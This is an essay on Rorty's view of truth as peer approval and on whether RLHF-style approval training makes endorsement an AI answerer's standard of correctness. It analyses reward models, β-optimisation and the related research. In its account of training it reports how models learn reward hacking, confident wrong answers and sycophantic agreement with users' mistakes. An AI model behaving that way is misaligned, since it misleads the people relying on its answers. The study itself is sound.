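# Rorty's account of truth as peer approval and the training of AI answerers on human approval

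## Training an answerer on approval, and the question Rorty raises

Approval training is a way of improving an AI system that answers questions, here called an answerer, by rewarding it for answers that people endorse. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. People called raters compare or score the answers, though for much of the process a model that imitates their choices does this instead. The arrangement recalls a remark by the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007), who wrote in 1979 that truth is what our peers will let us get away with saying. Whether approval training makes endorsement the answerer's standard of correctness depends partly on what "standard" means and partly on what training does to a model.

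A visitor asked about cake pans on LMArena, a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. According to one reply, a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The other gave the difference correctly. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter. The visitor voted for the wrong answer. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, found this vote while checking 500 from the site, and disagreed with 52% of them. It attributed the cake-pan vote to the wrong answer looking more confident. The chosen answer was clearly wrong, but the vote doesn't show the visitor's motive, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to think poorly of unpaid voters.

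Hedging puts a correct answer at a disadvantage. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which are trained on raters' choices to predict which answers they would prefer. The test used questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some replies. A sensible scorer who knows the subject would rank a flat correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a flat wrong one last, since a hedge at least warns the reader. All five models scored flat wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking out the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

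If a developer trains an answerer on verdicts like these, the answerer might learn a false belief about cake pans, a habit of leaving out "I'm not sure", or a more general tendency to write whatever a hurried reader will accept. The vote fits all three equally well, so which one training is likely to teach depends on how a vote changes the model.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

Training starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers first train it on example questions and answers until it replies to a question instead of continuing it. The recipe that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, which became the template for later work, used about 10,000 such examples, then 33,000 prompts for the comparisons that raters make, then 31,000 prompts for the final stage (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

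For the comparisons, the developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt from the model. Raters pick the one they think better, or rank them all. If several raters have looked at the same answers, the developers must also combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Nobody can pay people to judge the enormous number of answers that the last stage will produce, so the developers fit a reward model to the choices they have. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

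P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A over B, r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for A gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

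The formula has no term for correctness. A correct answer scores higher only to the extent that correctness, or something correlated with it, influenced the raters. The scores will track accuracy fairly well when raters checked the facts, but will depend on whatever else influenced them when they could not or did not check.

In the last stage, the answerer repeatedly writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the answerer's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what they want and optimising too hard for it exploits its errors. Gaining reward through these errors, without doing the intended task any better, is called reward hacking. Raters do not see the new answers, and their earlier choices affect the answerer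 only through the reward model.

An older experiment shows how much of a score can come from wording alone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open-source reward model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. By the formula, the gap between the plain and doubtful averages means the plain opening should win about 99.7% of the time, before either reply has said anything that could be right or wrong. The human choices behind this model showed the same preference, but much more weakly: in its training datasets, raters chose texts with expressions of doubt 9% less often than plain ones. How such a slight preference grows in training is part of the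 case against approval training. This reward model is also one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested two years later, and the four newer ones also scored hedged replies lower.

### Variants, and rewards that need no judge

Some developers skip some of these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the answerer directly on the pairs, making it more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. The cake-pan vote would influence the answerer under DPO too. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that almost everything one can say about the role of raters in RLHF also applies to any method that trains on human preferences.

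Other schemes replace the human rater with a model. One common version gives an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the prompt, and combines its marks on each criterion into one reward. This is still approval training. Unlike a choice between two answers, a rubric can make accuracy a separate criterion, but the accuracy mark is only as reliable as the judge.

With a verifiable reward, the developer instead checks the answer against a known result, such as a reference solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that a program must pass, and rewards it according to the check, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. If the cake-pan question had come with the areas of the two pans, a simple program could have rewarded the answer that lost the vote. People are still involved, because someone wrote the reference solution and chose the problems. *A Cheap Verifier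 is Good Enough* (September 2026) adds that being able to check an outcome does not settle what to reward or by how much, and lists style, consistency and length among the other things a developer might want to reward. Still, the verifiable reward for a given answer depends on agreement with a result fixed in advance, and fluent writing cannot change that result. Such checks exist mostly for mathematics and coding, though, and much of what people ask an answerer has no answer key.

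Developers in 2026 use both human approval and verifiable rewards, often to train the same model. Lambert, whose account is current to September, describes RLHF as one part of a longer process and says most of the innovation has moved to verifiable rewards. Coyne, writing in the same year, calls RLHF the dominant method among those that train on preferences. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason largely with verifiable rewards, then added a final stage that combined them with reward models of general preference. The leading laboratories do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot say how much of a current model's training depends on approval.

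### Why the reward sounds like Rorty

Rorty's sentence comes from *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. In full, as an essay on his reception in Forma de Vida quotes it, truth is "what our peers will, *ceteris paribus*, let us get away with saying" (*ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal"). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, states that under RLHF, developers optimise the AI to give responses "that the human rater endorses". If we replace peers with raters, and getting away with a statement with winning a comparison, Rorty's sentence reads like a specification of the reward. It also covers failures, because an answerer gets away with an error that no rater notices and loses no reward for it.

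Rorty's sentence fits training on human approval less closely than it seems to. Peers in a conversation can object, ask for reasons and take measurements the next day, whereas a rater only compares two texts. Rorty himself later granted that the sentence was misleading because it left out reality. The larger difficulty is that his sentence is about what truth is, while the Google DeepMind line is about what a training process rewards. Getting from one to the other, or from either to a claim about the finished answerer, requires further premises, which the word "standard" makes easy to miss.

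### Four things "standard" can mean

The claim that endorsement is the answerer's standard of correctness may be a claim about what the word "true" means. On the ordinary view, the wrong answer about the pans is false because of the sizes of the pans, and it would stay false even if every visitor to LMArena voted for it. A philosopher might hold instead that truth is nothing more than what some community would accept. This dispute predates language models, and measuring a reward model will not settle it.

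Or the claim may concern what the designers wanted from the system, which can change from one question to the next. Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer, with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. If the designers want a poem that readers like, then readers' liking is the goal, and a rater who reports it honestly cannot be mistaken. In the pan example, the designers presumably want the cook to get the right size, and they use raters as a fallible way to find out which answer achieves that. Coyne similarly distinguishes raters who supply evidence about some fact from raters who have the authority to decide how the system should behave, and complains that developers seldom make clear which they mean.

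Designers may want accuracy but reward something else, so what the reward measures is an empirical question. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of answers and another to mark specific errors in them. Factual errors lowered the quality score, but much less than a refusal to answer did. The researchers then had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers and gave the cautious ones the lowest quality ratings. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68, though the researchers cannot tell which drives the other. The true error rate is also an estimate, because it relies on the researchers' own "expert" labels. Even so, the raters' verdicts in this experiment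 were at best an imprecise measure of accuracy.

The remaining question is what the trained model comes to pursue, meaning where its answers tend to go across many situations, including ones that training never covered. Pursuing something in this sense need not imply a wish. A reward makes some outputs likelier than others, but it doesn't give the model a description of the reward. A model that has learned to report the truth will score well wherever raters can recognise a correct answer. So will one that has learned to predict what raters accept and, on many questions, one that has only picked up habits, such as writing flat declarative sentences without hedges. While raters judge well, the rewards barely distinguish these three models. The differences show when a rater is wrong and the model has the information to answer correctly. Finding out what happens then takes experiments on trained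 models.

Each of the four senses can apply with or without the others, and much loose argument comes from confusing them. The fact that developers reward endorsement does not show that truth is endorsement, just as paying a surveyor according to the client's satisfaction would not change the area of a field. Nor does it show that the answerer seeks endorsement. The designers' good intentions do not guarantee that the reward follows accuracy. And someone who agrees with Rorty about truth can still call the cake-pan answer wrong, since one hurried voter is hardly all of our peers, and most of the others would reject the answer once they had measured the pans.

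## Rorty's view of truth, and those who apply it to AI

Rorty's phrase about what our peers will let us get away with saying comes from a longer sentence on page 176 of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. There he describes philosophers who want truth to be more than what the American pragmatist John Dewey called "warranted assertibility" (roughly, having good enough grounds to assert something). The phrase is Rorty's gloss on Dewey's term. He thought these philosophers had never explained what this something more was, and he doubted that anyone needed it. Quoted alone, the phrase looks like a definition of truth, but Rorty was trying to persuade philosophers to stop defining truth.

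In the book, Rorty attacks the idea that the mind works like a mirror and that knowledge is accurate reflection. If the idea were right, someone would have to inspect the mirror, and philosophers had seen this as their job since the seventeenth century. In Immanuel Kant's version, the most influential, the senses supply raw material and the mind adds concepts. According to the entry *Richard Rorty* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty's key claim is that "theory of knowledge" makes sense as a separate discipline only if we can distinguish what the senses give us from what the mind adds.

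Rorty borrowed much of his case against this division from two other American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine. Sellars argued that a sensation can cause a belief without justifying it. A patient's flushed face may cause a nurse to believe that he has a fever, but it is a reason for that belief only among people who accept that flushed faces go with fevers. Quine argued that we never test a belief against experience on its own, because we can always keep one belief by giving up another. If the thermometer reads normal, the nurse can still believe that the patient has a fever by deciding that the thermometer is broken. If Sellars and Quine are both right, we can never compare a belief directly with reality. Measuring a cake pan tells us a good deal, but it does so by giving us another belief, about the tape measure, which we would also have to defend if anyone challenged it. Rorty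 concluded that to understand knowledge we should study how people justify beliefs to one another, and that this leaves nothing for a theory of how the mind accurately mirrors reality to explain.

Many readers took the remark as a definition anyway. When the philosopher Cheryl Misak pressed Rorty on it, he called it "incautious and misleading hyperbole" in a reply published in 2010, three years after his death. Misak presents this as a retreat to a more sensible pragmatism. *Rortian Liberalism and the Problem of Truth* (2021), an essay in the online magazine Erraticus, defends Rorty and calls her description slightly misleading, because he still denied that aiming at truth differs in practice from aiming at justification. Price (2026) disputes that denial in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*.

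Rorty had disowned the definition much earlier. In 1980 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim complained that the book "socialised" truth. As Voparil (2026) recounts in *On Not Selling Human Freedom Short*, Rorty replied by distinguishing the claim that there are no truth-makers, meaning no special items that make sentences true, from the claim that social approval is the only truth-maker. He asserted the first and rejected the second. Anyone who holds that an answer is true because people approve of it is therefore treating approval as a truth-maker, and Rorty held that there are none.

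Two years later, Rorty (1982) compared pragmatists to secularists who see no point in research into the will of God. Such secularists do not offer a rival theory of God's will. Pragmatists, he writes, likewise have no "relativistic" or "subjectivist" theory of truth and "would simply like to change the subject".

### Three uses of "true"

Rorty did not want to stop people from using the word "true". In a 1986 essay, *Pragmatism, Davidson and Truth*, he distinguished three uses of the word. One is to endorse a statement. Suppose that Ana tells a visitor that the last bus leaves at 11:40, and her brother, who often takes it, says "That's true." He could have endorsed her statement just as well by nodding.

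A neighbour who has seen roadworks on the route might tell Ana that her belief is perfectly justified, since she checked the timetable, but may not be true. Rorty calls this the cautionary use of "true". The neighbour is warning Ana that someone who knew more might reject her belief, and that the visitor could be stranded by acting on it.

The third use is disquotational, as in the statement that the sentence "The last bus leaves at 11:40" is true if and only if the last bus leaves at 11:40. The first half is about the sentence, which is why it has quotation marks, and the second half is about the bus. Somebody describing a foreign language needs such statements, for instance to record that a certain Finnish sentence is true if and only if it is snowing, even though they look empty when both halves are in the same language.

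The second half of the sentence about the bus doesn't mention passengers, peers or approval. Even if everyone at the stop accepts that the bus leaves at 11:40, nothing in Rorty's account lets us infer that it does. He also can't be defining truth as justification, because if the two words meant the same, the neighbour's remark would contradict itself, like "she's a widow, but perhaps her husband never died", and the cautionary use of "true" would have no purpose. Near the end of his life he even wrote that eternal and absolute truth is "the only kind of truth there is", while adding that we find out what is true only by reaching a consensus, which may not last.

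Rorty did hold that truth depends on people in one respect. In a passage that New Learning Online's *Richard Rorty on Truth and Language* reproduces, he distinguishes the claim that the world is out there from the claim that truth is out there. He accepts the first as common sense, since most things in space and time have causes that do not include human minds. He denies the second because only sentences are true or false, and people make sentences. Without speakers, there would still be mountains but no true descriptions of them.

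A realist will object that the neighbour must be cautious about something, and that if a justified belief can fail to be true, truth must be something more than justification. Rorty's reply is that the neighbour is pointing to other people, such as those who know about the roadworks. This reply works when somebody might find out, but it works less well for facts that nobody will ever recover, such as how many passengers rode the last bus on some wet Tuesday in 1951. Rorty could fall back here on the disquotational use and grant that "There were fourteen" is true if and only if there were fourteen, whether or not anyone counted. He would add that granting this doesn't help anyone count passengers. The realist will answer that the objection was never about helping anyone count. The two sides seem to me to be asking different questions, since Rorty asks what the notion of truth does for inquirers,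 while the realist asks what makes an answer true when inquiry has nothing more to offer.

### Better audiences and good peers

Rorty holds that we always justify a belief to someone. A doctor may satisfy a patient that a drug lowers blood pressure by saying that she has prescribed it for years, but other doctors will want to see a trial, and a statistician may ask how many patients dropped out of it. A claim that satisfies one audience can fail with the next, and Rorty argues that there is no final audience, because we can always imagine one that is better informed or more imaginative. Physicists in 1890, for example, assumed that two events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all. Their belief was justified to the best audience of their day, and more information of the usual kind would not have led them to the alternative that Einstein later thought of.

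C. S. Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, tied truth to the opinion inquirers would finally settle on. Rorty objected that we could never know we had reached it. In a passage quoted in *Delirium Quantum* (2009), he allows that inquiry would have a higher aim called truth if there were ultimate justification, "before God, or before the tribunal of reason", but he thinks we have only finite human audiences. People justify their beliefs to one another anyway, he says, much as stomachs digest food without needing a goal called health.

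On Rorty's view, no vote can guarantee truth, however many voters there are or how well qualified they are. He still thought some audiences were much better than others. Answering Susan Haack, one of his fiercest critics, he said his own standard was the best, most critical and most informed audience he could imagine. For him, good peers are above all willing to hear the other side. He wrote that a serious inquirer tries to connect her own jargon and goals with other people's, and he described frivolous people as incurious and self-absorbed.

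Rorty offered unforced agreement as a replacement for the philosopher's idea of objectivity. He admired scientists less for any special method than for their habits of relying on persuasion instead of force and listening to colleagues who disagree. He used "solidarity" to mean belonging to such a community and wanting to bring more people into it. The wish to be objective then becomes a wish for as much agreement as possible, among as many people as possible. The word "unforced" excludes agreement obtained by a government that jails doubters, but a skilful advertiser forces nobody, and Rorty gives no rule for such cases. He could say that the buyers would withdraw their agreement once they learned how the advertiser had won it, which again appeals to a better-informed audience.

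His hostility to any authority above this conversation had a political source. The philosopher Robert Brandom, a former student of Rorty's, draws a parallel that Voparil quotes: we should reject the authority of objective reality over what we believe, as we should reject God's authority over what we do. Rorty accepted that the world causes beliefs, and that a man who believes the road is empty would change his mind if a bus knocked him down. But a person who claims to have reality on his side is still making a claim, and others may ask for his reasons. The vice Rorty had in mind, in the words of the Norwegian philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, is the impulse to "short-circuit" the search for a resolution through talk.

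Critics replied that this leaves the conversation without a standard. Jürgen Habermas argued that if "true" means only "justified to us", we have no reason to seek agreement outside our own group. Hilary Putnam thought Rorty could not tell a genuine reform from its opposite. Voparil, drawing on Ramberg, answers that a community's practices already contain standards its members can use to criticise it. Rorty's own example was a culture that worries because slavery and pogroms once seemed right to its ancestors. That worry gives its members a motive to ask whom they are ignoring now, and it requires no neutral standpoint.

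The answer works only for people who already worry, and Rorty accepted that limit. He considered his moral view much better than a Nazi's, but admitted that the two of them had no neutral ground on which to argue about it. Erraticus adds that telling the Nazi he is objectively wrong would not persuade him any better. That is a fair point about the Nazi, but Habermas was asking what reason the rest of us have to keep widening the circle, and Rorty can offer only the habits and hopes of a particular culture.

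### "Getting things right"

Rorty changed his mind about one thing late in his career. In 2000 Ramberg criticised his reading of Donald Davidson, an American philosopher they both admired. Davidson had asked how anyone comes to understand a stranger's speech. If the stranger says "autobuz" whenever a bus goes past, the listener guesses that the word means "bus". The guess relies on the stranger being mostly right about what is in front of her. If she might be wrong about everything, no pattern in her speech would show what she meant. Davidson called this triangulation because it takes two speakers and a thing they both respond to. Rorty's remark about peers had included the speakers but omitted the thing they respond to.

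Ramberg argued that Rorty could bring the world back into his account and make room for "getting things right" while still opposing representationalism. Rorty agreed, as Penelas (2026) explains in *Ramberg on Rorty's final vocabularies*. Rydenfelt (2026), in *Remnants of Representationalism*, quotes Rorty's admission that it had been a mistake to go from attacking truth as accurate representation to "a denial that true statements get things right". The later Rorty can therefore consistently say that the answer which won the cake-pan vote got the pans wrong.

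Rorty kept the view that there is no search for truth distinct from the search for happiness. "Happiness" here means getting more of the things we want when we invent new ways of describing the world. Physicists talk about positrons and the ancient Greeks talked about Zeus, and each way of talking picks out certain patterns. Rorty says that no pattern is more real than another and that they differ only in how useful they are for human happiness. We can even be right about Zeus, since anyone who says Athena was his mother is wrong. We can therefore get things right within a way of talking, but which way of talking to adopt depends on what is useful for us to talk about.

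Rydenfelt thinks we cannot treat the choice of a vocabulary as practical and the choice of a theory within it as empirical. He points out that Quine had already rejected a similar division. Quine also thought that physical objects and Homer's gods differ only in degree, as devices for ordering experience, but he called belief in the gods a scientific error because talk of physical objects has ordered experience better. If talk of Zeus loses to talk of positrons partly because it predicts badly, then people discover by trial which vocabularies are useful, and the world affects which vocabulary survives as well as what we say with it.

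Rorty could answer that prediction is only one of the purposes people have, and that they still have to decide how much it matters. A funeral and a physics laboratory call for different ways of talking. That is a good reply about funerals, but Rydenfelt's argument is stronger when the purpose is already fixed, because Rorty's reply does little to help someone who wants protection from lightning choose between prayers to Zeus and a lightning rod.

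### Leibo and colleagues on disagreement without end

Some researchers have applied Rorty's view to the design of AI. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from his remark that moral progress is more like sewing a huge quilt than getting a clearer vision of something true and deep. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

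Leibo and colleagues think much work on AI safety depends on an unstated premise that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's axiom got other geometries that were just as consistent, and Leibo and colleagues want to see what AI safety looks like without assuming convergence. They take lasting disagreement as the normal case and ask how people who disagree can live together. On this view, a system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting, as when a technical-support assistant makes a joke that would be fine if a comedy writer had asked for it. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and no single authority would set those norms for everyone.

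Rorty used the quilt as an image of moral progress. Leibo and colleagues go further and do not assume that people will converge on any kind of question. They argue that what we are tempted to call "facts" depends on epistemic norms, which are a community's rules about what counts as good evidence. One group trusts repeatable experiments and another trusts the wisdom of its elders. They consider these norms as culturally contingent as any others, for two reasons. First, people raised in a culture cannot reliably tell its essential rules from its silly ones, because others punish breaches of both in the same way. Second, people everywhere depend on inherited techniques without knowing why they work.

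The obvious objection is that some disagreements can be settled by checking. Two people who disagree about whether the last bus leaves at 11:40 can go to the stop and see. More information may not settle a dispute like one of the paper's own examples, in which a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The paper's evidence about inherited techniques also supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. It cites a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, in which people took turns adjusting weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster from one participant to the next, although the participants' understanding did not improve. So people can improve a technique without understanding it. But the wheel's speed did not depend on the participants' norms, and they used that speed to decide which changes to keep.

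Leibo and colleagues partly anticipate this. They separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and they deny that "anything goes". They also say that whether people converge is something to study, not to assume. On that reading, the bus is a case in which ten minutes is enough to find out whether people converge. This makes the position consistent but weakens the bolder claim. If people of every culture would settle some disputes by checking at the bus stop, the standards for settling those disputes are not contingent in the way that table manners are.

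Rorty replied differently, by explaining why some questions are easier to settle than others. In *The Contingency of Language*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he describes philosophers who think that science discovers truth but that the notion is out of place in politics and art. He disliked this division. *Texts and Lumps* (1985) attributes the hardness of a fact to a community's earlier agreement about what would follow from an event. We settle the dispute about the bus quickly because we agreed long ago about clocks and what counts as leaving, but no such agreement covers the baker. Rorty also allowed that objectivity and agreement are clearly distinct when we talk about particular objects, though he thought the distinction faded as talk became more general. Earlier agreement explains well why the bus question has a quick answer, but not why the answer is 11:40 rather than 11:50.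 That depends on when the bus left, and after the exchange with Ramberg Rorty had no reason to deny it.

An answerer that adapts its reply about the baker to the community it serves may be behaving appropriately, and Leibo and colleagues make a reasonable case for allowing that. But if it adapts the departure time to what the community believes, people will miss the bus. Many questions mix the two kinds. Whether a city should close a street to cars, for example, depends on traffic counts and on what its residents want from a street. A developer who follows the quilt model would have to separate these parts before deciding which of them local norms may shape.

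### Language models and truth by consensus

A second line of argument starts from how language models work. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, interpret these models through Brandom's inferentialism, which explains the meaning of a sentence by its place in reasoning instead of by what it pictures. Someone who understands "This apple is red" knows that it supports "This apple is coloured" and rules out "This apple is green". On this view, speakers keep track, like players keeping score, of what others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim.

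Arai and Tsugawa think Rorty's view of truth suits a model that has learned from text alone. Such a model is connected to the world only through its training text, the human feedback used in RLHF or DPO, and its conversations with users. People can change all three at will, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world. They write that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to "believe" it.

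They conclude that the best theory of truth for conversational models is a consensus theory, on which a community of language users settles what is true. Whether a model's sentence is correct depends on people's feedback and on the reward model built from it. A poor rating works as a sanction, like a frown at a wrong move in a game. When the model calls a sentence true, it expresses commitment to the sentence and does not claim that it matches the world. They extend this account to training in which models rate one another without human involvement. This comes close to saying that training on approval makes approval the standard of truth, at least for the model.

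The rainbow-coloured apples illustrate the theory but also pose a problem for it. If the raters had learned from the same altered text and rewarded the answer, all parties to the feedback would agree, but the apples in the shop would still be red. Arai and Tsugawa describe such changes as distorting the truths of the world, which makes sense only if something other than the feedback determines what colour apples are. Their premise is also weaker than it looks. Nothing guarantees that a thermometer shows the temperature, since someone can repaint its scale, but most thermometers do.

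Brandom himself insists on the difference between what people do and what it is correct to do, and criticises theories that reduce the second to the first. If a correct answer were simply one that earned a high reward, no reward could be mistaken, and reward hacking would be impossible by definition. Arai and Tsugawa respond by distinguishing an outside observer, who sees only that raters tend to choose certain answers, from participants, who treat those choices as following a norm. This distinction explains how a norm and a physical process can exist together, but not how a participant can tell when the raters have broken the norm.

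They could do better by enlarging the community whose consensus counts to include everyone who talks with the model or acts on what it writes, among them people who buy apples. These people would reject the rainbow-coloured answer, and by their standards the reward was wrong. This appeal to a better audience, which Rorty also makes, answers the apple objection. But it requires a large concession, because the training reward becomes one fallible judgement among many and no longer determines what is correct. Rorty would also have objected that a consensus theory is still a theory of truth, and that it treats social approval as what makes statements true, which he had refused to do in 1980.

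It is also uncertain whether a language model belongs to the community at all. Brandom's score-keepers ask for reasons and answer for what they say, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether a language model uses concepts in this sense. Rorty sets a similar condition in his reply to Ramberg. He writes that describing counts as describing only if it follows rules and the people doing it talk about one another as agents, which includes treating one another as capable of error. We adjust a thermostat that is set wrongly, but we don't accuse it of a mistake. People both adjust language models and accuse them of mistakes, and neither Brandom nor Rorty wrote his theory with such a case in mind.

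Their argument covers only models whose only input is text. Many current answerers also take in images and run programs, which gives them other contact with the world. People can doctor a photograph or tamper with a program too, but when a model runs code it has just written and the code crashes, the crash does not depend on anybody's approval.

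## The view that approval training replaces truth with endorsement

If an answerer writes a program that crashes, approval training penalises the crash only if the judge runs the program or spots the bug. Critics of approval training start from this dependence on the judge. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. The reward for an answer depends on the world only through the judge.
2. Where the judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, the wrong answer earns the higher reward.
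3. Strong optimisation makes the answerer give the wrong answers that the judge prefers.
4. Training therefore moves the answerer towards what its audience will endorse, true or not.

Wherever approval is the only reward, the reward depends on the judge by construction. The judge can still take account of the facts, as when a rater looks up a capital city before choosing an answer. An error that raters prefer also earns a higher reward by construction, apart from the reward model's own mistakes, because developers fit the scores only to the raters' choices. How often judges prefer errors is an empirical question. The claim about optimisation is partly mathematical and partly empirical, because one can prove where an ideal training process would end, but not that a real one gets there. The conclusion is only as secure as these premises, and it concerns the answers that training produces, not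 whether the model seeks approval.

### From a majority to near-certainty

GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only to continue text, sometimes repeated the myth that people use just 10% of their brains. Suppose an answerer is equally likely to repeat this myth or correct it, and 70% of raters prefer the myth. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits the raters' preferences best when the myth's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the correction's.

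The effect of this gap depends on a number that developers choose, usually written β (beta). In the standard set-up, they look for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. β is the price of moving. At a high price the model stays near where it began, and at a low price it moves a long way for a little more reward. The best trade-off has an exact solution:

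probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With two answers, the odds of the myth against the correction are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.85/β). At β = 1, the model repeats the myth 70% of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.5 the figure is about 84%, and at β = 0.1 it is over 99.9%. The same calculation gives the share of wrong answers in other cases:

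| β | 70% of raters prefer the error; the model starts at 50% wrong | 70% prefer the error; the model starts at 1% wrong | 52% prefer the error; the model starts at 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.3% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 5.2% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 98% | 69% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.97% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO share this optimum and gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. β also means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

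The last column shows how training can amplify a slight preference. If raters choose a plain answer over a hedged one 52 times in 100, the model that best satisfies the training objective at β = 0.01 almost never hedges.

A mistake that the starting model rarely makes can still become common after training. At β = 0.1, an error that appears in 1 of 100 answers before training appears in 98 of 100 afterward. To stay below 1% after training, the error would have to start out rarer than about one in 470,000. Some answers are that rare, and raters' preferences then have little effect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that an answer with zero starting probability stays at zero, however much raters like it, and reports experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, in which a lopsided starting model led to this kind of collapse.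 What the model learned from its original text therefore still limits how much approval can change its answers.

The formula does not favour falsehood. If 70% of raters preferred the correction, the same calculation would almost eliminate the myth. Slocum and colleagues add that some sharpening helps where raters err at random, because it works like a majority vote. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement was noise. The critics' argument therefore applies only to errors that most raters share.

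### Agreeing with the person who asks

If raters prefer agreement, that preference would produce shared errors on many subjects at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training on such a preference makes a model more sycophantic, meaning that it fits its answers more to what the person asking believes. Suppose a question contains a mistake. If answers endorsing the mistake are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers the starting model might give, compared with all the answers it might give, optimisation makes them more common. Raters influence the outcome through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones.

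Suppose that a user is sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model corrects the user half the time, always with the same answer, and otherwise gives one of ten agreeing answers, each equally often. For nine of these, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction. The tenth adds that astronauts steer by the wall, and 99% of raters prefer the correction to it. The agreeing answers therefore score lower than the correction on average, and very mild optimisation (β = 10) slightly reduces agreement, from 50% to 49.5%. Strong optimisation (β = 0.1) removes the absurd answer, which raters catch, but makes the nine plausible ones they let through more common, so the model agrees 87% of the time.

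Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Drawing more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others.

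The researchers had told the model which side to take, so the proportion might differ for answers a model gives without being told. The result supports the critics on a large minority of the questions but contradicts them on the rest, where more optimisation made the answers more accurate. It refutes the argument that approval training always moves answers away from truth, but not the narrower argument that it does so on subjects where raters are weak.

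### From predicted falsehoods to "bullshit"

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) considers models trained by reinforcement learning on people's reactions to their text, such as a crowdworker's score, a click, a sale or a political donation. It predicts that such a model will probably produce some falsehoods if people do not reliably penalise them, because checking a claim takes longer than noticing that it is witty or appealing. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The owner may only want clicks, and the model only needs to generate plausible falsehoods and learn which kinds score well.

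Their prediction was conditional. They were most pessimistic about advertisements and headlines, and thought that raters who checked statements carefully against clear criteria might teach a model to be truthful. *Are language models rational?* (2024) offers philosophical support for this possibility, arguing that training a model only to continue text does not make truth its standard of correctness, whereas human feedback can reward truthfulness. If that is right, approval training may introduce the standard that critics say it removes.

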